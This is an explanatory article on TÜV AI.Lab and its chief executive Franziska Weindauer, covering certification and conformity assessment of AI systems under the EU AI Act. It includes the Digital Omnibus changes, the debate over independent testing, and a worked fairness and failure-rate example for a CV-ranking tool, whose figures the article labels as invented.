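# Franziska Weindauer of TÜV AI.Lab on certifying AI under the EU AI Act

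## Who Franziska Weindauer is and what TÜV AI.Lab does

Franziska Weindauer is the chief executive of TÜV AI.Lab, a German company that works out how to test artificial intelligence. Five TÜV companies founded it as a joint venture in October 2023. Most Germans know these inspection firms from the regular roadworthiness check on their cars. Weindauer works on how to show that an AI system is safe enough to sell.

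In the European Union this is partly a legal question. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to risk. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a "provider". For some kinds of system, the provider has to show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. The Act gives few measurable thresholds, so somebody has to decide what evidence is enough.

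Weindauer came to product testing from politics. She has a background in European studies and attended universities in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Turkey. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, she has been an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, head of policy at Bitkom (Europe's largest digital industry association), and senior adviser on digital policy in the Federal Chancellery, the German Chancellor's office. Bitkom's *Franziska Weindauer*, a speaker biography, gives the same account. Neither source gives years, but both list the Chancellery first, which suggests that it was her last job before the lab. None of these was an engineering post. She worked closely with the people who make digital law in Brussels and the Chancellery, and for companies subject to it at Bitkom.

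Weindauer also starts from the law in her public teaching. On 19 September 2024, seven weeks after the AI Act came into force, she and Alexander von Janowski, the lab's AI certification manager, gave a session at an event on AI in small and medium-sized firms. The session, *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* ("Testing and certification of AI in practice") (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024), opened with an overview of the Act, followed by a discussion, an exercise in classifying AI systems, and then the technical testing of fairness requirements.

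Weindauer and von Janowski note on their slides that the Act regulates applications of AI and not the technology as such. Image-recognition software carries few duties if it sorts holiday photos but heavy ones if it looks for tumours. Testers therefore normally assess a system with a stated purpose. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, do not fit that scheme well, because they can do many kinds of task and developers build them into many systems. Weindauer and von Janowski list these models separately from the Act's four risk classes.

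### How product testing works in the EU

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. TÜV SÜD (2025) traces its origin to 1866, when it began as an association for inspecting steam boilers, and now has around 30,000 employees in about 50 countries. TÜV inspectors now test much more than boilers. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) describes inspectors who pelt solar panels with hailstones and drive over electric-car charging cables to see how much crushing the cables can take.

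Boilers are still a good example of how the system works. EU law requires a boiler to hold its pressure safely, but does not say how thick the steel must be. Engineers settle that in a technical standard, which also specifies how to run the pressure test. Once the EU cites such a European standard in its Official Journal, it counts as a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not use it has to make the whole argument for safety alone.

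A conformity assessment shows, before a product is sold, that it meets the legal requirements. It is called internal control if the provider does it alone, and third-party assessment if an organisation independent of the provider does it. Where EU law requires a third-party assessment, the tester must be a notified body, which is a testing organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

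The name comes from the notification procedure. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a guide from the German federal regulator, a national authority first verifies that a testing organisation meets the relevant legal requirements. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states that it has designated that organisation. This verification usually rests on a separate check called accreditation, in which a national accreditation body examines whether the testers are competent. TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), a position paper from the TÜV companies' trade association, treats accreditation as one of the pillars of the system. The association has an obvious stake in that view, but the reasoning is sound, because a certificate is worth little if nobody has checked the competence of the organisation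 that issued it.

The manufacturer, not the tester, affixes the CE mark as the last step. According to TÜV SÜD, the manufacturer does this on its own responsibility after completing the technical documentation, confirming that the product conforms to every applicable directive and issuing an EU declaration of conformity. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the mark alone that anyone outside the company examined the product. Under the AI Act, if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

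All of this belongs to the New Legislative Framework, a common set of EU rules for product laws that dates from 2008. Weindauer and von Janowski told their audience that the AI Act follows the same pattern. The EU took a procedure it already used for machines and medical devices and applied it to software that learns from data.

The transfer is not straightforward. The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which are those that are part of a regulated product or used in a listed sensitive area. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, a conformity assessment has to confirm such a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things, for its whole life cycle. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of each. For a system that reads X-rays, that means deciding how many missed tumours are acceptable, and in which patients. The standard for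 a boiler supplies the number, but where an AI standard does not yet supply one, the provider and the tester have to come up with it themselves.

Testers are also in short supply. TÜV SÜD told customers that the designation of notified bodies for AI was still under way, and the European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act listed delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the law's start. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail how the law's requirements for testers also depend on the kind of assessment. Most high-risk systems will not be assessed by an outside tester anyway, because the Act leaves them to internal control.

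### What the lab does

TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen own TÜV AI.Lab. According to EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a partner profile from a European project, the lab aims to translate the legal requirements for AI into practice and to make Europe a "hotspot" for safe and trustworthy AI. To do so, it develops quantifiable conformity criteria and suitable test methods, and supports the writing of standards. TÜV SÜD describes the lab in nearly identical words, so this is the lab's stock description of itself, not independent confirmation.

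A tester needs both a criterion and a test method. If the requirement is that a system must not discriminate, a criterion might be that error rates for men and women may differ by no more than a fixed amount. The method specifies how to measure that difference, including which data to use, how many cases to test, and what to do about groups too small to measure. With both, two testers who examine the same system should reach the same verdict. This may be one reason five separate companies would rather develop criteria together than each on its own, though the companies have not said so and this is an inference.

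The name seems to be older than the company. An undated event notice, klicksafe's *TÜV MeetUp*, introduces Dirk Schlesinger, then chief digital officer of TÜV SÜD, as "Head of TÜV AI Lab". This suggests that the joint venture of 2023 had a forerunner, led by Schlesinger rather than Weindauer.

When MIT Sloan Management Review asked whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, Weindauer disagreed. She said most "still behave like a rabbit caught in headlights", aware that something is coming but too paralysed to respond. She blamed a lack of knowledge and qualified staff, and also "missing frameworks and guidelines developed by knowledgeable actors in the field". Such frameworks are more or less what her lab produces, so her answer comes close to a case for it, although she was talking about companies that use AI and not about why five TÜV firms set up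 a joint venture. Her answer describes a real difficulty for companies, but also a demand for her own product, and she offered it as a "feeling", without figures.

The lab's most visible product so far is the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool. The news digest *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘TÜV’* reported on 31 July 2024, the day before the Act came into force, that the lab was developing a free tool for risk classification. The Navigator turns the legal text into a series of multiple-choice questions, with references to the passages behind them, and sorts the user's system into one of the Act's classes. TÜV SÜD summarises the classes like this:

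| Risk class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | none given | Banned since February 2025 |
| High | AI in medicine, critical infrastructure or human resources | Strict duties on transparency, security and oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots | Transparency duties |
| Minimal | Simple games | No specific requirements |

Classification comes first because everything else depends on it. A provider who wrongly files a recruitment tool under minimal risk will skip the whole conformity assessment, and TÜV SÜD puts the possible fine for breaking the high-risk rules at up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of global annual revenue. The Navigator can help a firm without a legal department see whether it has a problem, but the result depends on the accuracy of the user's answers, and TÜV SÜD warns that the tool does not replace a legal evaluation. It also does not test the AI system,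 so a correctly classified system can still be a bad one.

The lab also took part in MISSION KI, a German initiative that began weeks after the lab did. The announcement, VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), names six partners: TÜV AI.Lab, VDE itself, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the auditing firm PwC Germany, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. In it, Manfred Rauhmeier, managing director of the engineering academy acatech, asked for a result that would be "usable, proportionate and adaptable". According to acatech's *MISSION KI*, the initiative aimed to develop and try out testing standards and base a voluntary quality label on them.

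That label is part of voluntary certification, in which a company chooses to obtain an outside test and certificate that no law requires. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* describes the partners' work as a minimum quality standard for low-risk systems, compatible with the AI Act and usable across industries. A company that meets the standard can stand out from competitors but gains no legal status, since the Act does not require such systems to be tested. The lab may be drawn to low-risk systems because it can try out criteria where mistakes do little harm, but the partners do not give that as their reason.

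The EUSAiR project is more closely tied to the law. It deals with regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision before they sell them. The lab contributes to the operational requirements and the compliance standards. EUSAiR names four people from the lab, Weindauer and von Janowski among them, along with an AI solution architect.

### Who sells the tests and who lobbies for them

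EUSAiR and TÜV SÜD both say the lab does development work. Neither lists testing customers' products or issuing certificates among its tasks, and neither describes it as a notified body. Von Janowski's job title, AI certification manager, could easily give the impression that the lab itself certifies AI.

The lab's owners do the selling. One of them, TÜV SÜD, had its own quality framework for AI in 2020, three years before the joint venture. It offers training, risk assessments and certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Such a certificate covers the organisation and does not show that any particular product works. TÜV SÜD has also introduced its own test mark for low-risk AI, at first for products such as energy-saving automatic sliding doors and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses. When the trade association announced a joint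 TÜV certificate for AI in September 2026, it named "the TÜV organisations" as the issuer and did not name the lab.

Both EUSAiR and TÜV SÜD call the lab an "independent" joint venture. It is independent of the companies whose AI it studies, but not of the testing industry, which owns it and stands to earn money from AI certification. A lab with these owners is unlikely to conclude that outside testing is unnecessary. Its criteria may still be right, and inspectors who have spent decades looking for how machines fail are sensible people to ask.

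The trade association, the TÜV-Verband, is a third organisation, and its work is political. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026), gives its goal as a workable interpretation of the AI Act with the highest possible level of protection, above all for high-risk uses such as medicine and transport. The association and the lab sometimes publish together. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* presents a joint white paper from autumn 2026 that calls for independent testing of the most capable AI models. *Frontier-KI*, in the trade magazine manage it, points out that this is a political demand and not existing law. Because the white paper gives the position of two organisations, it is weaker evidence of what Weindauer personally thinks than her answer about the rabbit in the headlights.

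## Which AI systems must be tested by an outsider, and the case for testing more

The AI Act requires outside testing for only some high-risk systems. In their 2024 session, Weindauer and von Janowski used a decision tree to identify which ones. They called it a simple heuristic and warned that it leaves out some exceptions. The actual rules on classification and conformity assessment are in Articles 6 and 43 of the Act. They differ from the tree in several places, and some of these differences change whether a company needs an outside tester.

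### The decision path

The decision tree begins with two annexes to the Act. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, such as education, credit and law enforcement. A system that falls under neither is not high-risk, and its provider only has to check whether transparency duties apply.

Annex I has two sections. Section A covers products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, and for AI in these products the tree leads to testing by an outsider. Section B covers mostly vehicles, ships, trains and aircraft. The tree labels AI in these products high-risk with "(currently) no requirements", because the Act leaves its requirements to be added later through the transport laws.

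Article 6 covers fewer AI systems than the tree does. AI in a Section A product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. Weindauer and von Janowski give these two conditions on a separate slide. So for physical products the Act creates hardly any new outside tests, but it adds questions about AI to the tests manufacturers already have to go through.

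Some of these manufacturers can avoid the outside tester too. Certain product laws let a manufacturer choose internal control if it has followed harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and confirms that a manufacturer keeps this choice when it builds in high-risk AI. To keep it, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

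Article 43 requires internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The eighth is biometrics, which covers systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies or read their emotions. Providers of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If they have applied them only in part, or if no such standards or specifications exist, they must use a notified body.

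The tree has no branch for biometrics. On another slide, Weindauer and von Janowski group biometric systems with law enforcement and migration, apparently as the uses that may need an outside test. That group is too broad, because biometrics is the only Annex III area in which notified bodies have a role. When a biometric system is intended for the police or migration authorities, the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products already on sale) takes the notified body's place, which may be why the slide includes those two areas.

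Article 6 also lets some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class altogether. The slides give four grounds:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
- it only prepares for an assessment

The provider decides whether one of these applies, and nobody outside the company has to agree before the sale. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can ask for the documents.

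### Three examples

Software that marks suspected tumours on a scan is itself a medical device, and EU medical-device law requires a notified body to assess nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. The software therefore meets both conditions in Article 6 and is high-risk. The notified body examines the AI requirements as part of the medical-device assessment, so the provider goes through only one procedure.

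A tool that screens CVs falls under employment, one of the eight areas in Annex III. (Weindauer and von Janowski list only seven areas and omit employment, although elsewhere they use HR systems as their example of high risk.) If the tool only converts applications into a common format, the provider can probably rely on the exception for narrow procedural tasks. If it ranks the applicants, the provider cannot, because the exceptions in Article 6 don't apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating how well someone is likely to do a job.

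The decision tree can mislead because it reduces the four exceptions to a single question, whether the system has an "assistance function". The provider of a ranking tool could honestly answer yes, since a recruiter still makes the final decision, but the tool would still be high-risk under the law. The provider would have to meet all the requirements but would check its own compliance, without an outsider.

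Whether face recognition software needs an outside test depends first on its purpose. The high-risk list in Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the one that unlocks a phone. Software that searches camera footage for a known person is high-risk, and who must test it depends on the available standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider choosing today would therefore need an outside test by a notified body. Once the missing standards are published, providers that apply them can test the software themselves, so fewer outside tests will be compulsory.

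### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The slides give August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in Annex I products, but both dates have since been postponed. In the Omnibus, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparations in the member states. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The new law came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have taken effect. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, gives the same original and revised dates in its overview for companies.

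| System | Route | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour-detection software | Notified body, within the medical-device assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| CV-ranking tool | Internal control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition in camera footage | Notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

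As of December 2026, no provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment yet. A notified body must still assess the tumour software, but under medical-device law.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. A CV-ranking tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for years, although a vendor that often updates its software may find it hard to rely on this exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

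The Omnibus also reduced the number of products that the Act covers directly. In the biggest change, the European Union moved machinery, which the slides list first in Section A, to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation now determines whether a machine with AI needs an outside tester.

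For products that remain in Section A, the definition of "safety component" now matters more. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an outside test only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

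More cuts may follow, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where an existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that parts of the Act need not also apply. When lawmakers reopened the Act two years after adopting it, they did not change the routes for Annex III, leaving CV screening, credit scoring and exam grading to internal control.

### The argument for more outside tests

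Weindauer and von Janowski describe these routes on their slides but don't argue there that more systems should be tested by an outsider. The TÜV-Verband made that argument while the EU was still negotiating the Act.

TÜV-Verband demanded in its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), a statement for a hearing in the German parliament, that a notified body check every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale, including systems for public services. It also wanted to remove internal control as an option for biometrics. It repeated the demand in its *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), recommendations for the final round of negotiations.

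The association's main reason is that a notified body is independent. It neither builds nor uses the system, so in the association's view it has no stake in the result, whereas a provider that assesses its own product loses money if the product fails. The association adds that testers have the trained staff and equipment, and says its members know from other fields that manufacturers often lack them, though it gives no figures. It also notes that EU law already requires notified bodies for medical devices and lifts. That shows lawmakers have found outside tests worthwhile before, but not how many faults the testers found that manufacturers had missed.

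I think the case for independent testing is stronger for some systems than for others, and the Act does not always follow it. The Act requires an outside tester for software that detects tumours but not for a tool that screens CVs. If the software overlooks a tumour, the patient falls ill and a doctor may eventually trace the mistake. If a CV tool marks down women over fifty, each of them receives an ordinary rejection and cannot see the pattern. Complaints are therefore a weak safeguard against a biased CV tool, and a check before sale would be more useful there.

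 The comparison has limits, because an outside tester would first need an agreed measure of fair ranking.

The TÜV-Verband's other main argument is that the Act can miss risky AI inside products. Article 6 relies on existing product laws to decide which products are risky enough for an outside test, but lawmakers wrote many of those laws before anyone put AI into the products. Most consumer products need no third-party assessment today, so the AI in them would never count as high-risk, however much it changed what the product does. The association gave the example of an AI toy. A doll that talks with a child can do harm that a test for loose parts will not find. In 2023 the TÜV-Verband asked for a legal duty to review all the listed product laws with AI in mind. The request seems reasonable even to someone who thinks most products need no outside test, because it asks only that lawmakers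 reassess the risk.

The association also opposed letting providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk class, which it called a back door. Under Parliament's version at the time, providers would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to respond. The association expected the authorities to struggle to meet that deadline, and proposed that the Commission define the critical uses more precisely instead. The final Act kept exceptions that providers apply themselves.

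The third part of the case is trust. *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, a TÜV-Verband press release of 7 September 2026, reports survey findings that 79 percent of Germans fear incalculable risks from AI and that 53 percent of AI users trust its results to be correct. These figures measure trust rather than safety, since people can distrust a reliable system or trust a bad one. A user who doubts a chatbot's answers may have noticed its mistakes. The figures also don't show that certification would make people trust AI more.

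The association published them to announce the voluntary joint TÜV certificate. Pilot partners were already trying it out, and other companies were to get it from the end of 2026. Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) introduced the plan with two questions users ask, whether their sensitive data are safe with an AI and whether its answers are right. A certificate could help with the first question, but for the second it could at best show how often a system is right, while users want to know whether the answer they are reading is right.

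### Who pays, and who has the time

The TÜV companies would earn money from the tests their association wants to make compulsory, which is an obvious objection to its case. The AI-generated summary of Juergens's article in *Die Zeit* describes the prospect as a lucrative business. Lobbying and technical work have also been closely linked from the beginning. In its 2022 statement, the TÜV-Verband presented a "TÜV AI Lab", apparently the forerunner of Weindauer's, as its own way to work out requirements for AI and support future test standards.

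A financial interest does not make an argument wrong. A company has a reason to go easy on its own product, no matter who points it out. The interest matters more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as the claim that manufacturers lack competence. It also matters more for how much testing the testers call for, since they have little reason to look for high-risk systems that would be fine without a test.

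Providers pay the notified bodies that test their systems, so a body that fails too many systems may lose business to a more lenient one. The association's claim that notified bodies have no conflict of interest covers their stake in the product but not this dependence on customers. Its answer is accreditation and continuous state supervision, and in 2023 it asked for uniform designation rules so that notified bodies in all member states would meet the same standard. The conflict is worse under internal control, where the provider employs the people who do the checking.

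For a small group of AI systems, the European Union has now partly separated choosing the tester from paying it. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those that are part of very large online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the tester acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment if it performs badly. In practice this will mostly affect biometric systems. The same arrangement could be used beyond big technology companies, and it answers the objection better than accreditation does because it weakens the tester's reason to please the customer.

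The cost of an AI assessment is harder to judge without reliable figures. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly gave Brussels more time. She criticizes the requirements themselves, which a provider has to meet whether or not an outsider checks them. An outside test adds a fee and a delay, and the delay can hurt a start-up more. The provider may also have to repeat the test, because a substantial modification of a high-risk system triggers a new assessment.

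In 2023, the TÜV-Verband acknowledged the burden on small firms and start-ups and suggested public funding to reduce it. That would shift the cost to taxpayers, which is defensible if the public gets safer systems in return. The Omnibus takes a cheaper approach by letting small and medium-sized firms submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and run a simpler quality management system. These changes reduce paperwork but do not shorten the wait for a tester.

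The queue for testing could become the most practical obstacle. The European Union has tried to shorten it by letting notified bodies for products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if the authorities have already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for Annex I products start to apply. A testing organisation that works under several product laws needs to apply only once. These measures make it easier to register existing testers without training any new ones.

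The 2022 demand for wider outside testing would require many more testers. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes that define which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. Eleven codes cover product laws, three cover biometric systems, and others cover the underlying technology, such as systems that process images. Recruitment, credit scoring and education have no code because providers in those areas don't have to use a notified body. If the EU made outside tests compulsory for all of Annex III at once, providers would have to wait for authorities to designate testers.

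The EU could instead extend outside testing one area at a time. Article 43 already allows the Commission to move the other Annex III areas from internal control to notified bodies without a new law. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence on the first point can only start to accumulate after December 2027, when providers begin to assess their own systems under the Act.

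## How an AI system is tested, and what makes it hard

The provider or notified body checking an AI system has to turn legal requirements into measurable criteria. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. It does not specify the metrics or the thresholds.

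The CV-ranking tool shows what this involves, because the requirement sounds so simple: the tool must not discriminate. Article 10 tells the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to do something about them. The concern is not far-fetched. Kutz, Göbels and colleagues, in *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a white paper from the time when the EU was still negotiating the Act, looked at a public database of AI incidents and attributed almost half of them to ethnicity or gender. (The database only contains cases that became public, so it says little about how common such harm is.)

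Weindauer and von Janowski put fairness testing on the agenda of their 2024 session, but their slides contain no worked example. The example below is not theirs, and its figures are invented.

### From a legal requirement to a verdict

The tester begins with the intended use. Suppose the provider sells the tool for ranking applicants for office jobs at German companies, where a recruiter reads only the CVs that the tool shortlists. The test should then use CVs from people who apply for such jobs. A good result would not show how well the tool ranks nurses for a hospital. This step is easy to get wrong. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing group that is not among the lab's owners, lists inadequate definitions of the domain among the typical errors it has met in AI projects.

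Next, the tester needs a measurable property that stands for "does not discriminate". Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and experienced recruiters have separately judged who is qualified.

| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 350 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 300 | 210 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 50 | 65 |
| Shortlisted in total | 350 | 275 |

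One obvious measure is the selection rate. The tool shortlists 35 percent of the men and 27.5 percent of the women, so a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 79 percent of a man's, which looks unfair. Another measure is the selection rate among qualified applicants. By that measure the tool treats men and women alike, because it shortlists 60 percent of the qualified applicants in each group. It also shortlists 10 percent of the unqualified applicants in each group.

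A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, the tool's selection rate for that group is 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q). If q differs between men and women, so do the selection rates, unless the tool shortlists qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. The provider could equalise the selection rates by shortlisting 75 more women, but then qualified women would have a better chance than qualified men, or unqualified women a better chance than unqualified men.

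Choosing the measure is a value judgement. Someone who trusts the recruiters' verdict on who is qualified will probably prefer the second measure. Someone who suspects that the recruiters marked women down for having spent years working part-time will prefer the first, because the second would build that bias into the test. Better data could show whether the recruiters were biased, but not how far software should make up for unequal careers.

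The provider also has to choose a threshold. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and at 79 percent the tool would fall just short of that threshold. EU law has no such number. Suppose the provider instead chooses the measure for qualified applicants and allows a gap of five percentage points. Five is also a judgement, since the mathematics doesn't rule out three or eight. The provider has to set the number before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick one that the tool already meets.

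Gathering the evidence takes the most work. The developers must not have used the test CVs for training, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and still do badly on new ones. (TÜV AUSTRIA also lists "data leaks" as a typical error, which in machine learning usually means this kind of overlap.) There must also be enough CVs. In the invented example, the measured gap between qualified men and women is zero, but with 500 men and 350 women the margin of error is nearly seven percentage points either way, so the test does not show that the tool meets a limit of five. That would take almost twice as many applicants, and far more would be needed to draw conclusions about, for instance, women over fifty with a foreign degree.

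The tester can also send in pairs of CVs that are identical except for the first name. This takes little effort and catches a tool that reacts to the name itself, but it misses a tool that penalises gaps in employment, which women have more often.

For a CV tool, the provider itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, since the Act leaves the assessment to internal control. It could restrict the tool to jobs for which it has enough data, and say so in the instructions. After the sale, it has to monitor the tool under a plan that the Act requires for high-risk systems. A sensible plan would recalculate the gap every few months from real applications and set in advance the size of gap at which the tool is taken off the market. This is awkward because the provider would need someone to judge the applicants whom the tool rejected, and recruiters bought the tool to avoid reading those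 CVs.

### Updates after the test

Weindauer and von Janowski named four difficulties in testing AI. One is that developers change their systems often, sometimes significantly, so testers must monitor them continuously and partly recertify them. Some systems also keep learning after release. The two concluded that certification processes need rethinking.

Juergens describes the nervous moment every two years when an inspector looks over an old VW Polo. Two years is a reasonable interval for a Polo because it changes slowly and in ways inspectors know, such as rust and a loose exhaust, but a CV tool can change overnight. If its provider built it on someone else's general-purpose model, an update to that model can shift the ranking even when the provider's own code stays the same.

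The Act deals with part of this. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A provider could declare that it will retrain the tool each quarter on new applications, and state how far the tool's behaviour may change. This works well for planned changes but does little for an unexpected update from a supplier.

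Existing voluntary schemes take a simpler approach. Under *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), TÜV Saarland Solutions' public requirements for its AI seal, the customer must assess the likely risks to the people affected before using the system, and review that assessment at planned intervals and after every significant change. That review does not necessarily include repeating the measurements, which are what matter for the CV tool. By late 2026, the rethinking that Weindauer and von Janowski asked for has produced rules about when to reassess a system, but no cheap way to do it.

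### Failure rates

An engineer who knows the steel and the load and has decades of records can work out how likely a valve is to fail. Weindauer and von Janowski say that testers cannot calculate such probabilities for AI models and have few statistics and little experience that they could apply at scale.

Nobody can calculate a neural network's failure rate from the billions of numbers inside it, but a tester can estimate the rate by sampling. For example (the calculation is the author's, not the lab's), a tester might run 3,000 representative CVs through the CV tool to check for a clear-cut failure, such as losing a page and ranking an applicant without her last ten years of work. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent. A tester who finds none can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the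 failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of tests run without a failure. To get it below one in a million, the tester would need about three million CVs without a failure. Even a rate of 0.1 percent matters for software that many companies use, since it allows up to 1,000 lost pages in a million applications.

The result also holds only if real use resembles the tests and the model stays the same. But applicants may start using a CV template that was not in the test sample. Some may hide instructions to the software in white text on a white page, and an average failure rate does not measure how often the software fails when people are trying to make it fail. After an update, the tester's 3,000 clean runs strictly speaking apply only to the earlier version. How much they still count depends on how much the update changed, which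 is hard to know without testing again.

So "cannot calculate" is a little too strong, though the practical problem is real. Testers have gained experience since 2024, but much of it remains within the firms that sell the tests. TRUSTIFAI, the joint venture that runs TÜV AUSTRIA's AI testing, says it has applied its method in numerous projects but doesn't say how many systems failed or why. The TÜV-Verband publishes yearly defect rates for cars by model, and a similar table for AI systems would help more than another framework.

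### Methods and standards

The shortage of test methods has partly eased, but it has also become more confusing. In 2024 Weindauer and von Janowski said that research on AI testing was partly still in its early stages, above all for general-purpose models, and that many areas lacked established test procedures, metrics and benchmarks.

Since then several organisations have written down what they would test. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the results of MISSION KI, the initiative in which the lab was a partner: a quality standard and an online portal for the structured evaluation of AI systems below the high-risk threshold. TÜV AUSTRIA has a test catalogue, TÜV Saarland has its seal, and the German TÜV companies are preparing a joint programme. There is not yet an agreed method among these, and a provider can still choose the scheme that suits its product. Kutz and colleagues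 had already pointed out that such private labels lack a standardised test process, though they accepted that an outside test against private criteria can count as a certificate.

The MISSION KI standard also does not cover the applicant-ranking tool in this section's table, because that tool is high-risk. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the agreed methods for such systems, but they are late.

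According to Kutz and colleagues, the EU asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, partly on the basis of existing international standards on data quality, risk management and AI management systems. Once the EU has published a standard, the national bodies have to adopt it. Kutz and colleagues expected most of the standards to be finished in 2025. They also cited a German roadmap from 2022 that listed 116 needs for AI standards, some of them specific to one industry, and given the length of that list, 2025 looks optimistic in hindsight.

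The one standard published by 21 October 2026, on quality management, covers how a provider organises its work, including who approves a release, who keeps the records and who handles complaints. A provider can follow such a standard in full and still not know whether a gap of five percentage points is acceptable. In December 2026 it still has to settle the numbers in the fairness example on its own, as it did when the Act came into force.

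The last difficulty on the slide is that law, technology and standards all keep changing, so developers, testers and users must constantly adapt. The slides' own start dates for high-risk systems are already out of date, because the Digital Omnibus has replaced them. The extra time gives the standards a chance to catch up with the law, but it does not help them keep pace with the technology, because a committee needs years to write a standard and developers can produce a new model in months or less. Standards would probably become outdated more slowly if they prescribed how to choose, justify and document a measure rather than the measure itself. However, two testers could then follow the same standard and reach different verdicts, which standards are meant to prevent.

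### Are companies testing at all?

Weindauer told MIT Sloan Management Review that most organisations were not ready for the risks of AI, citing missing frameworks and a lack of qualified staff. The magazine does not date her answer, so some of the newer schemes may have appeared after it. These schemes do less about the lack of staff, because even a good test catalogue is of little use to a company where nobody understands the results.

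Few figures are available on what companies actually do. A 2026 study of AI security cited by *manage it* found that roughly half of the companies that use AI test their applications. That fits Weindauer's impression fairly well, although she was talking about risk management in general, and a company can test a system without managing its risks. The percentage also does not distinguish between an employee who tries out a chatbot for an afternoon and a team that runs thousands of test cases and compares the results with a threshold.

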